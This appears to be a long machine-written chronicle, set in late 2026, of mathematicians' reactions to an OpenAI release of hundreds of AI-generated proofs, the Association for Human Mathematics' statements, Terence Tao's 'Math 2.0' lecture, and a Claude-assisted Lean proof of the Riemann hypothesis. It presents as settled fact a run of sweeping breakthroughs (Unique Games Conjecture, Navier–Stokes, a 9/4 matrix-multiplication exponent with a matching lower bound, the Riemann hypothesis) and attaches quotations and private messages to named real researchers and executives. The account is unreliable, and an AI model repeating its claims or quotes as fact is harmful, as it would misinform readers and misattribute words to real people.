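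Buckmaster, who had accused OpenAI of taking up his approach to Navier–Stokes, also thought that older mathematicians had a duty to protect their younger colleagues' ideas and recognise their contributions. People often say that mathematicians do their best work early in their careers. Buckmaster (2026), in *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, predicted that the saying would soon be true in a new sense, because today's graduate students and postdocs will decide what the subject becomes. A student whose only good idea turns up in a company's paper is in a much weaker position to fight publicly for credit than a professor with a permanent job.

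Students also need suitable problems. A supervisor looks for a question that is hard enough to be worth a doctorate and easy enough to answer in a few years, and the October release took away hundreds of questions at once. Tao had argued on the social network Mastodon on 8 September that AI was using up worthwhile problems faster than people could replace them. He compared this to a country surrounded by ocean running out of drinking water. Anyone can invent a new problem, such as finding some absurdly distant digit of pi, but mathematicians would learn nothing from solving it. Worthwhile problems lead to other questions and are neither too easy nor hopeless.

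Established researchers also felt the loss. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a 2022 Fields medalist, reported that the release contained claimed solutions to every major open problem he had ever publicly mentioned, including those in his grant proposals. He had expected a few of them to be on the list, but not "all at once" or "with such nonchalance."

Calegari tried to answer Duminil-Copin with an example from history. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein announced a programme to finish the classification of finite simple groups. He declared it complete in 1983, but Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith needed another two decades to deal with one remaining case. Solving the famous problem reduced interest in the subject, and mathematicians moved to other areas even though good questions remained, such as John Conway's favourite, why the Monster, an enormous symmetry structure, exists at all. Calegari compared the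 October release to someone dumping the whole classification in a group theorist's office in 1970, on smudged sheets scattered over the floor.

He wanted mathematicians to work through OpenAI's proofs again and write revised versions, as Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon did for the classification. He also wanted departments to hire people who look for the ideas that a quick solution has missed. His example is only partly reassuring, because it shows that a field can have plenty left to discover after its central problem is solved, but also that many people leave anyway. Those group theorists also had ten years to adjust.

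The release also created work for referees. Lee pointed out that some long, technical papers take years to review. Even if two referees each spent only a week on each of the 719 manuscripts left after the withdrawals, the reviews would take about 28 person-years. Referees don't need to check the logic of the main result in 300 of the papers, because it has been verified in Lean, but someone still has to judge whether the argument is new, whom the paper should cite and what others can learn from it.

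Tao feared that this last step would happen less and less often. After the release, he complained in a Mastodon thread quoted by Fortune that people were using AI to solve problems although they "have no interest in the broader field itself". He also warned that AI solutions lead to fewer seminars, workshops and collaborations than traditional breakthroughs. Mathematicians would then get the answer without the months of discussion that used to spread the ideas behind it.

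### Fascination with particular results

The theorem about the zeta function astonished mathematicians the most. Alex Kontorovich said in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) that a human author would win "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked" for it. Tim Santens, whose reaction Proofs and Prompts collected, had thought of such a result as "complete science fiction". Leech and colleagues judged that at least three results in the release were at the level of a Fields Medal.

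Mathematicians can be astonished by a theorem without reading its proof, so the reactions of specialists who opened the papers are more informative. Dana Moshkovitz, a theoretical computer scientist, had spent many years working towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns problems such as splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Finding the best split of a large network seems to be hopelessly slow, but a fast method guarantees at least about 88% of the best possible number of links. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is as hard as finding the best split.

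OpenAI's model produced a proof of the conjecture, with a Lean file. In *The Mathocalypse*, Moshkovitz's husband, Scott Aaronson (2026), published some of the text messages she sent him that night. She said that the paper was impossible to read without AI help, that it named earlier work without explaining how the proof got around known obstacles, and that many of its citations were irrelevant. She had to ask GPT-6 Astra to assemble basic claims that were scattered through the paper.

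But the proof also gave her a research question within a day. It relies on a new code (a way of representing information so that errors can be detected) that she called "some alien craziness". She still suspected that a more natural proof exists, based on a different code. The model had also proved the main consequences of the conjecture without using the conjecture itself. She thought there was a lot to learn "from the aliens", and she could imagine a heavenly future for mathematicians with creative ideas that AI helps them check and carry out.

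The AHM's optional pledge would require members of its AI-free caucus to read that paper without the help she found indispensable.

Aaronson had his own reasons to be excited. In 2007 he and Greg Kuperberg had posed the unitary synthesis problem, which is whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any quantum operation if it had access to the right source of ordinary yes-or-no answers. The model's answer was yes, which most experts had not expected. It also found a way to compute the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, in fewer steps than a limit that had stood since the 1960s. The gain is tiny, since the formula Aaronson gives, taken literally, would save less than one step in a trillion on a signal of a billion numbers. He valued the result because it shows that the old limit was not fundamental, and he expected the new ideas in the papers to have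 practical uses once people understood them.

Other mathematicians were hopeful about the field as a whole. Daniel Litt, who in August had talked about the possible end of mathematics, agreed with Tao that the profession must change but told Fortune that "this is great for mathematics". The day before the release, Avigad (2026) wrote in *The Future of Mathematics* that he found the tone of mathematicians' blog posts about AI generally positive and encouraging. People from technology start-ups were surprised to hear this from him. His remark is not evidence of how his colleagues felt two days later, but it suggests that they had not been uniformly hostile before the release.

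### Tao's "Math 1.0" and "Math 2.0"

In the same Mastodon thread, Tao argued that the release marked the end of "Math 1.0", the period when solving open conjectures drove the field. *Terence Tao responde al volcado matemático de OpenAI* (Blanco, 2026) summarised the thread from Fortune's report. Tao explained the idea more fully in a public lecture at Caltech on 9 October and posted his slides the next day with a short note, *Math 2.0* (2026). He had planned the lecture more than a year earlier as a talk about machine-assisted proof, but changed it significantly because of recent events.

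He first argues that proofs of open problems used to be difficult and rare, often requiring a great deal of expertise, and that mathematicians built their institutions and incentives on that assumption. In his view, solving problems was a good proxy for the real, more valuable goals, because a person who solved a hard problem had usually understood something new.

Tao then explains why AI companies did so well in mathematics. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a correct proof, and a computer can check one. Proofs require no laboratory or outside data, and an enormous amount of the earlier literature is available digitally. These conditions suit machine learning, so the companies invested heavily, and the result is what he calls "proof abundance". Someone with enough computing power but no special knowledge can increasingly obtain solutions to problems that experts had thought difficult.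 Solving a problem is no longer a reliable sign that anyone has understood it, and Tao thinks that pursuing solutions blindly has become actively harmful.

He said that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved, even after massive spending on computing. OpenAI's own figures support this, since its model made no progress on about nine in ten of the 4,000 problems it tried. This is consistent with his warning about scarce problems, because a problem can be too hard for today's models and still be useless for training a student.

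In "Math 2.0", AI tools would help sustain the community of mathematicians and the role of mathematical understanding in real-world applications. According to Fortune, Tao wanted less emphasis on pure problem-solving and more on clear explanation, building communities and opening up new directions.

Calegari gave an example of what such a change might free people to do. Since he was 15 he has wanted to know what ζ(3) is. It is the sum of the reciprocals of the cubes, 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + .... Euler found exact formulas for the corresponding sums for squares and other even powers, but nobody has found one for cubes. Roger Apéry proved in the 1970s that ζ(3) is not a ratio of whole numbers. Calegari says the proof has inspired him for over 30 years because it hints at a deeper theory, and that its conclusion is a mere shadow of the interesting problem. He hopes AI will free mathematicians from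 getting stuck at the first natural conjecture they cannot prove.

A practical weakness of Math 2.0 is that hiring committees can see who solved a famous problem but would find it much harder to compare people's explanations or contributions to a community. The October papers were badly written, but OpenAI had promised to improve them, and if models learn to explain well, mathematicians who built their careers on exposition could face the same trouble as today's problem-solvers. Choosing which questions deserve attention seems safer, because it depends on what people care about. Mathematicians who love problems for their own sake, as Gowers said many do, would still have to accept lower status under Math 2.0.

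Tao reposted the statement by the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), but his position differs from the association's. AI tools are essential to his plan, while the AHM calls them a fundamental threat. He even has an AI system maintain a summary of his views on AI, which would fit poorly with the AHM's promise that members publish only their own writing.

### How the press in other countries framed the dispute

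Blanco, writing for the blog of the Argentine hosting company Donweb, warned readers not to attribute the AHM's appeal to Tao. He explained that a headline such as "Tao calls for an end to work with OpenAI" would be wrong because Tao had only reposted the appeal. Few reports were this careful, but most did not present the AHM as speaking for all mathematicians.

In Spain, López's headline referred to only "a part" of the mathematical community. Qué!'s *OpenAI suelta una avalancha de resultados matemáticos* (2026) led instead with experts who called the release "pure madness" and with the possibility that it would take years to understand. Its summary mentioned dozens of results, but there were hundreds.

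*「OpenAIとの協力を停止せよ」人間中心とAI共存で数学界対立*, an article on the Japanese business site ビジネス+IT, opened its headline with the AHM's demand that people stop cooperating with OpenAI. The rest of the headline described mathematicians as split between putting humans at the centre and coexisting with AI, and the summary introduced the AHM as a mathematicians' organisation. Readers would have understood that other mathematicians disagreed with the AHM, but the division is too simple, because Tao wants both to keep humans at the centre and to coexist with AI.

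The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi came closest to treating the AHM as the whole profession. The headline of its 9 October 2026 report combined the news of more than 370 solved problems with a call to boycott OpenAI, and the summary attributed the call simply to "mathematicians". Although the word does not strictly mean all mathematicians, readers of the summary alone would not have guessed that the call came from a group with about 800 members.

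French coverage focused on the AHM's size. The title of Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026) implied that every member refuses to use OpenAI's technology, which the AHM does not require. The article itself was more accurate, explaining that avoiding AI in research is an individual choice and that joining the AHM is a public signature that does not bind journals or universities.

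In Australia and Britain the story was mainly about OpenAI and the shock it had caused. Lee collected the names people had given the release, including "carpet bombing" and "mathocalypse", and asked why OpenAI had done it and whether anyone could trust the results. *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?* (Cawley, 2026), on the British-based site TechRadar, reported experts' fears that AI's success with famous problems would cause serious trouble in the long run. Worry was more prominent than indignation in these reports.

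### How many mathematicians the AHM represents

On 21 October the AHM had 1,008 members, according to Actu Alt Plus, and 654 of them, or 65%, belonged to the caucus that had promised to keep AI out of their core mathematical work. An earlier list had 808 members, 532 of them in the caucus. The association grew by about a quarter in a few weeks, while the October statement was attracting ridicule. About three in five of the additional members joined the caucus, compared with about two in three of the earlier members.

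Saunders guessed that there were a few hundred thousand mathematics PhDs worldwide. The AHM's membership equals about 0.5% of that number if there are 200,000, and about 0.33% if there are 300,000. The true share is probably lower, because the AHM also admits graduate students without PhDs. News reports could not reasonably present such a small group as speaking for all mathematicians.

Other organisations are a fairer comparison, since most people in any profession don't join one. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) had 20,191 members in 2023, according to its *Who We Are*, but 15,831 of them were students and only 4,105 were ordinary individual members. The AHM had reached about a quarter of that last figure within six weeks. The comparison slightly favours the AHM, which recruits internationally and counts graduate students as full members. But the MAA does not ask members to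 give up consulting work or make a public promise about how they write.

The Fields medallists' declaration had nearly 8,000 signatures by 22 September, eight times the AHM's membership a month later. The gap suggests that far more mathematicians were unhappy with the companies than were willing to break with them. The comparison is inexact because signing takes a minute and commits nobody to anything, and some signatories may never have heard of the AHM. Someone could also agree with all of the October statement but not join because a collaborator works at Google.

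The opinions collected in October cannot show how common each reaction was among mathematicians, because the people who gave them either volunteered or were chosen by a journalist. A survey of a random sample would settle much of that question. The Verge heard from more than three dozen mathematicians, and Signal Desk reported that they used words such as "overwhelming", "surreal" and "unprecedented", which could express either delight or dismay. More than 600 people had answered AGMAI's online form, but its questions were about how OpenAI should release its results. Proofs and Prompts gathered over a hundred reactions and left out each writer's affiliation and career stage to make clear that everyone was in the same position. As a result, readers cannot check whether younger mathematicians were more frightened than older ones.

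The membership list does not show how many people support the October statement either, because most members joined before they could have read it. The Association for Human Mathematics claims to represent only mathematicians "who share these values".

### Criticism of the October statement from within the field

Aaronson made the same point less politely. In an update to his post on 9 October, he wrote that "something calling itself the Association for Human Mathematics" had condemned the release, and that its members speak for themselves and not for the mathematical community. He is a theoretical computer scientist who proves theorems, so he is harder to dismiss as an outsider than Hall or Kirsch. However, he also spent two years working on AI safety at OpenAI.

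He reported that people on social media had widely mocked the sentence "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." The first posts against the statement had reached few people, so his remark is evidence that the ridicule had spread within two days. He added his own joke, in which the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy asks Srinivasa Ramanujan who wanted all his bizarre new identities.

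The joke works because Ramanujan, then an unknown clerk in Madras, sent Hardy his formulas uninvited in 1913, and Hardy recognised their value. Hardy also asked for proofs, brought Ramanujan to Cambridge and worked with him for years to connect the formulas to the rest of mathematics. OpenAI's results, unlike Ramanujan's, came with proofs, but hardly anyone could follow them, so they too needed further work. Hardy's example therefore supports Aaronson's view that mathematicians should welcome unrequested mathematics, but also the AHM's view that a bare result leaves much undone.

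Aaronson's more serious argument was against the view that nobody should spoil mathematicians' fun by using AI to solve their problems. He called this position untenable because it offers no reason why holding back would benefit the public rather than mathematicians' careers. He added that it violates the principle that anyone may try to solve a mathematical problem, "even a hated corporation", and that nobody could enforce it, since anyone with a chatbot subscription would soon have access to similar abilities.

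The complaint about the public interest applies directly to the October statement. The other two arguments are against a ban, which the AHM never proposed. It appealed to mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, which they can decide to do without any enforcement. The spread of capable models does make that appeal look less likely to achieve much.

Aaronson was not defending OpenAI's conduct, and thought mathematicians and computer scientists should hold AI companies to account, both for how they treat research and for the much larger danger of a catastrophe for civilisation. He also inadvertently lent some support to one of the AHM's complaints. The AHM overstated the matter when it said that OpenAI claimed to derive its legitimacy from AGMAI. But Aaronson wrote that OpenAI had released the results on the recommendation of "its advisory group", although AGMAI is independent and had asked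 companies to stop such testing. If such a well-informed reader got that impression, the AHM had reason to worry about how OpenAI was using the group's name.

Calegari wrote that mathematicians would do better to work on how they hire, publish and train students, which they control much more than the behaviour of trillion-dollar companies. He did not mention the association, but his advice implies that the October statement was a poor use of the AHM's energy, since it concerned a quarrel with a company that could ignore it. The working groups the AHM had announced in September, on teaching, hiring and journal policies, cover almost exactly the subjects he recommended.

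## Late October to December: OpenAI's answer, the Riemann hypothesis and renewed ridicule

Calegari doubted that mathematicians could do much about how trillion-dollar companies behave. OpenAI did respond to them, first with money and then with some sympathy from its chief executive, but it kept solving mathematical problems.

### The Simons Foundation programme

On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026), a New York charity that has supported mathematics for decades, announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians cope with the rapid rise of AI in their field. OpenAI pledged $5 million, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026), but the partners did not say how the other $10 million is split between Anthropic and the foundation. The total includes resources as well as money, so mathematicians will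 get less than $15 million in cash.

Researchers send proposals to the foundation, which oversees the awards. The programme will pay for workshops, conferences and other activities in which mathematicians assess AI-assisted results, discuss how to use them and develop standards for reviewing them. OpenAI and Anthropic will also give researchers supported by the foundation access to AI tools and computing. On 19 October the foundation invited applications, due by 1 December, for *Targeted Grants to Math+AI Institutes* (2026). It is unclear whether these grants draw on the same money.

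The arrangement follows AGMAI's advice quite closely, since a non-profit body distributes the companies' money, but the amount is modest. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman to Infuriated Mathematicians*, put the cost of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution alone at around $10 million, twice the $5 million the company pledged. The pledge comes to about $13,000 for each of the 372 families of results in the October release if divided equally, which might pay for a small workshop but not for a postdoc.

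Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) linked the pledge to mathematicians' anger at OpenAI and used the AHM's sentence "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" as its summary. But OpenAI had already promised to fund workshops and conferences when it released the results, a day before the AHM published its statement, and AGMAI had asked for such funding a week earlier. The AHM may have added to the pressure on OpenAI to name a sum, but the idea of funding did not start with it.

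### The response to the AHM's call

The AHM wanted mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Everyone who joins the association promises not to work with commercial AI companies, so its membership list gives some indication of the response. About 200 people joined between early October and 21 October. Their signatures show sympathy for the boycott, but they don't show that anyone stopped working with OpenAI, because the list does not record whether any of the new members had been doing so.

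Actu Alt Plus suggested watching how many researchers joined the Simons programme. The number would be a useful comparison, since applying for a grant takes more effort than adding a name to a list. It would also show how strictly AHM members interpret their commitment. A member who won a grant to study OpenAI's proofs would be working for a charity, but might still be supplying the labour and expertise that the AHM wants to keep from the company.

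### Altman's answer

On 29 October, the podcast Cheeky Pint released *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talked about mathematics for about seven minutes. Landymore, citing a report in The Verge, wrote that Altman had never before directly acknowledged his company's effect on mathematicians. Altman accepted that OpenAI was disrupting their work but said that "on net, the world deserves to understand how the universe works". He added that he had "empathy for the method", perhaps meaning mathematicians' attachment to their own way of working. TechRadar's *Sam Altman defends OpenAI’s science blitz* quoted him as saying "we should not be sitting on a major fundamental science discovery".

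Few of OpenAI's critics would disagree with that last remark. AGMAI had wanted a prompt release. It objected to the testing on internal models, without which OpenAI would have had no discovery to withhold. Altman's broader claim, that the world deserves to understand the universe, is a better reason for continuing, but many mathematicians were complaining that they could not understand what OpenAI had published.

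Earlier in the interview, Altman himself had said something close to the AHM's most ridiculed sentence. Discussing AI models that are good at finding security flaws, he imagined the public asking, "who asked for this? Why are you doing this?" He treated these as fair questions and said the industry had not done a great job of explaining why the technology's possible harms were worth it.

### Checking the October results

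Mathematicians had not finished checking the October release by mid-November. EconoTimes reported that the entries were at different stages of review, and that the sign error behind the three withdrawals had undermined an argument and a construction that two papers depended on.

On 12 November Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who has long promoted Lean, published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarised them: does the formal statement match the informal one, does the code compile, does it prove the theorem as stated, and does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel (the small program that makes the final check on each step)? Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run these tests on many of OpenAI's October results.

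Even when a Lean proof passes these checks, the accompanying paper may not be correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, whose paper Torres also described, found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. When an AI model translates an argument into Lean, it may repair or replace steps. The theorem is then true, but the written proof may still be faulty.

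### A faster way to multiply matrices

One October result shows how far such work can get in seven weeks. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Computers often multiply matrices in graphics, engineering and AI. Multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns gives a matrix with *n*² entries. In the schoolbook method, each entry is a sum of *n* products, so the method takes about *n*³ multiplications.

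In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. A programmer can treat a large table as a 2-by-2 table of smaller ones, use the same method to multiply those, and keep dividing. Each time *n* doubles, the work grows sevenfold instead of eightfold, so the total is roughly *n*^2.81. Decades of research brought the exponent down to about 2.37.

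The method OpenAI published in October reduces the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25, as Maier (2026) explained in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, *n*³ is a trillion, *n*^2.37 is about three billion and *n*^2.25 is one billion. These figures leave out constant factors, which can be enormous. Such factors make the earlier methods with exponents near 2.37 useless in practice, and the exponent alone doesn't show whether the new method is any better.

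Outside researchers have since re-proved the October result, so it no longer depends on OpenAI's proof alone. On 24 November the company published the other half of the answer, a proof that no method can have an exponent below 9/4. Such a proof has to rule out every possible procedure, including those nobody has thought of, whereas lowering the exponent requires only one procedure that works. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, the smallest conceivable value because a computer has to write down *n*² entries, but the proof rules this out. The November paper includes a Lean formalisation of the exponent.

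This example refutes the AHM's flat denial that the release advanced mathematics. The exponent is a central question in theoretical computer science, the October method improved on decades of work, and people outside the company have verified the improvement themselves.

The AHM's idea of progress holds up better. It could say that the subject advanced when outside researchers re-proved the result, not when OpenAI uploaded a file. Aaronson had mocked the October statement, but he also wanted to keep human understanding "at the center of our enterprise", partly because mathematicians who understood the new ideas could use them. The AHM had closed its statement with almost the same request.

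On that view, though, the release was raw material for an advance, and the AHM should have said so. It could even have encouraged its members to work on the papers, since reading a public proof doesn't involve working with the company that published it. Matrix multiplication is also a favourable case, because it is a famous problem and many specialists wanted to know the answer at once. Less famous results may go unread for years.

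### The Riemann hypothesis and the AHM's second statement

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician involved in the Navier–Stokes dispute, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. It also covers the generalised hypothesis, which extends the original to a large family of functions related to the zeta function. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and Alpöge published no paper explaining it.

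After only six weeks, the new proof made the best-known theorem in the October release, on the zeros of the zeta function, redundant as a statement of fact. The theorem can still be valuable for its method, which mathematicians may be able to use elsewhere, but only if somebody understands it. This supports the AHM's view of what lasts in mathematics better than anything in its October statement.

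The Association for Human Mathematics wrote its response, *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the day of the announcement. The statement is again by the association's communications group, with no personal names. It repeats two ideas from the October statement, that AI companies use famous problems for publicity and that they are acquiring power over research, but is otherwise rather different.

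The AHM left out the lawsuits, AGMAI and the sentence about what mathematicians had asked for. That sentence would have been absurd here, because mathematicians had been asking for this work for more than a century. David Hilbert put the Riemann hypothesis on his list of problems for the twentieth century in 1900, and it has been one of the Millennium Problems since 2000.

The AHM also narrowed its claim about progress. In October it had denied that OpenAI's release "advances our subject". In November it wrote that the announcement "fails to advance mathematical understanding in the same way" as the century of human work behind it, during which attempts on the hypothesis shaped large areas of mathematics. The November claim is much easier to defend, because it allows that a proof may be correct and important while explaining little, and because every number theorist would recognise that people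 had learned a great deal from failing to prove the hypothesis.

In a new argument, the AHM wrote that no human being could reasonably claim to be responsible for such a document, or even to understand it, and that this way of producing proofs seemed designed to excuse people from responsibility. The first claim is a little unfair to Alpöge, who put his name to the proof. Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, whose reports Torres summarised, contrasted Alpöge's months of repeated, expert guidance of Claude with the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's October results. But Alpöge did not behave like an author who expects to answer for every line. He first said he had withheld a written version because it ran to more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he admitted this was a joke, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.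 The real figure was 60,000 pages, and he thought most of them would prove unnecessary.

The AHM also argued that the issue affected people outside mathematics, which its October statement had not done. Aaronson had complained in October that nobody explained why holding AI back would benefit anyone except mathematicians. The AHM now argued that scientific power leads to other kinds of power, which can threaten human lives, and that AI companies urgently need democratic oversight. The argument is thin, because the AHM gave no example of how solving a problem in number theory leads to such a threat.

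In October the AHM had asked mathematicians to stop working with one company. It now urged them to build a future in which research is "free from dependence on AI models and their corporate owners". This goes further than its membership rules, which let members use AI in their research, although members could use AI without depending on it.

### Whether anyone can be certain of the proof

The AHM's boldest claim in November was that no mathematician could confirm "with full certainty" that the proof is correct. One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof. Mathlib is the public library of definitions and theorems that most Lean proofs build on. The two communities had spent the day using Buzzard's four questions to check Alpöge's code.

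They first checked the wording of the theorem, because a Lean proof doesn't establish the hypothesis if its author has quietly defined the zeta function as something easier. Alpöge's code proves a statement of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Dozens of people then compiled the code without errors and obtained the same raw proof. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled.

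A subtler danger is that something in the 17 million lines might change the meaning of the final statement. To rule this out, volunteers wrote the hypothesis in a separate file that uses only Mathlib. Two independent programs compared that statement with the one Alpöge's code proves and found them identical. Lean also lets an author assume something without proof by declaring it an axiom, so a cheat could assume the answer. Sutherland found that the main theorems use only the three standard axioms of ordinary mathematics in Lean.

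Because Lean itself might contain a bug, the Lean and Mathlib communities exported the proof as plain data, which cannot run hidden code, and gave it to several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. All of them accepted it. Two of these checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false argument, provided that the usual rules of set theory are sound.

Some doubt remains in principle, because set theory might be inconsistent or every computer might have made the same error. But an inconsistency in set theory would undermine most of modern mathematics, including the proofs that AHM members publish, and nobody asks human authors to rule it out. No theorem has ever had "full certainty" if that means freedom from doubts like these, but the AHM was wrong if it meant the certainty mathematicians usually claim for a result.

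On the same day Ravi Vakil of Stanford, a member of AGMAI, posted a second proof, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the generalised hypothesis without AI. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. The reported problems may be repairable, but that evening Masullo's proof was far less certain than the first, which nobody could read.

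The timing partly excuses the AHM. Late on 20 November, Sutherland still listed two checks as unfinished, so the AHM would have been right to say that it was too soon to be sure. It would also have been right to say that about the value of the October results. Instead, it passed judgment both times.

The AHM might also have noticed that Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company whose proof he was checking. This fits the AHM's complaint that scientists must entrust their research to machines that companies control. It gives little reason to doubt the proof, because the checkers are separate programs and other people repeated the checks. None of these checks explains the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities said they looked forward to the work of explaining its new ideas, and Torres reported that Aaronson expected this to take years.

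### Renewed ridicule

The October statement circulated on X again in November, and people mocked the AHM again, including Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist and AI researcher. One tracker counted about 101,600 views, roughly six times the figure for the first hours in October but less than a hundredth of the views of OpenAI's announcement of the release.

The ridicule added little to the case that Hall, Kirsch and Aaronson had made within days of the statement, but by then researchers had re-proved one of the October results and an AI model had settled the Riemann hypothesis. A blanket refusal to see progress therefore looked worse than it had on 7 October. However, people who judged the AHM by its old text were attacking the weakest version of its position, and may not have known that it had since dropped the line they found funniest.

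News reports helped keep the older text in view and sometimes made it unclear whose it was. Landymore wrote that "top mathematicians" had blasted OpenAI's release and linked those words to the AHM's unsigned statement on Tao's blog.

Some mathematicians were also losing patience with how their colleagues presented themselves. On 4 November Proofs and Prompts, which publishes the AHM's texts, ran an essay whose title urged readers to reject the "Neurosis, and Terrible Messaging, of our Loudest Voices" and promised a case for optimism. The title does not single out the AHM, and the loudest voices that autumn included several Fields medallists.

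In its November statement, the Association for Human Mathematics answered some of its critics indirectly, by claiming less about progress and more about the public interest. It did not mention any critics, and it neither defended nor withdrew the October wording.

On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main lecture theatre of Cambridge's mathematics department to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about how the Riemann proof works, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The turnout was contrary to Tao's fear that AI solutions would lead to fewer seminars and workshops than human ones, at least for the most famous problem of all.
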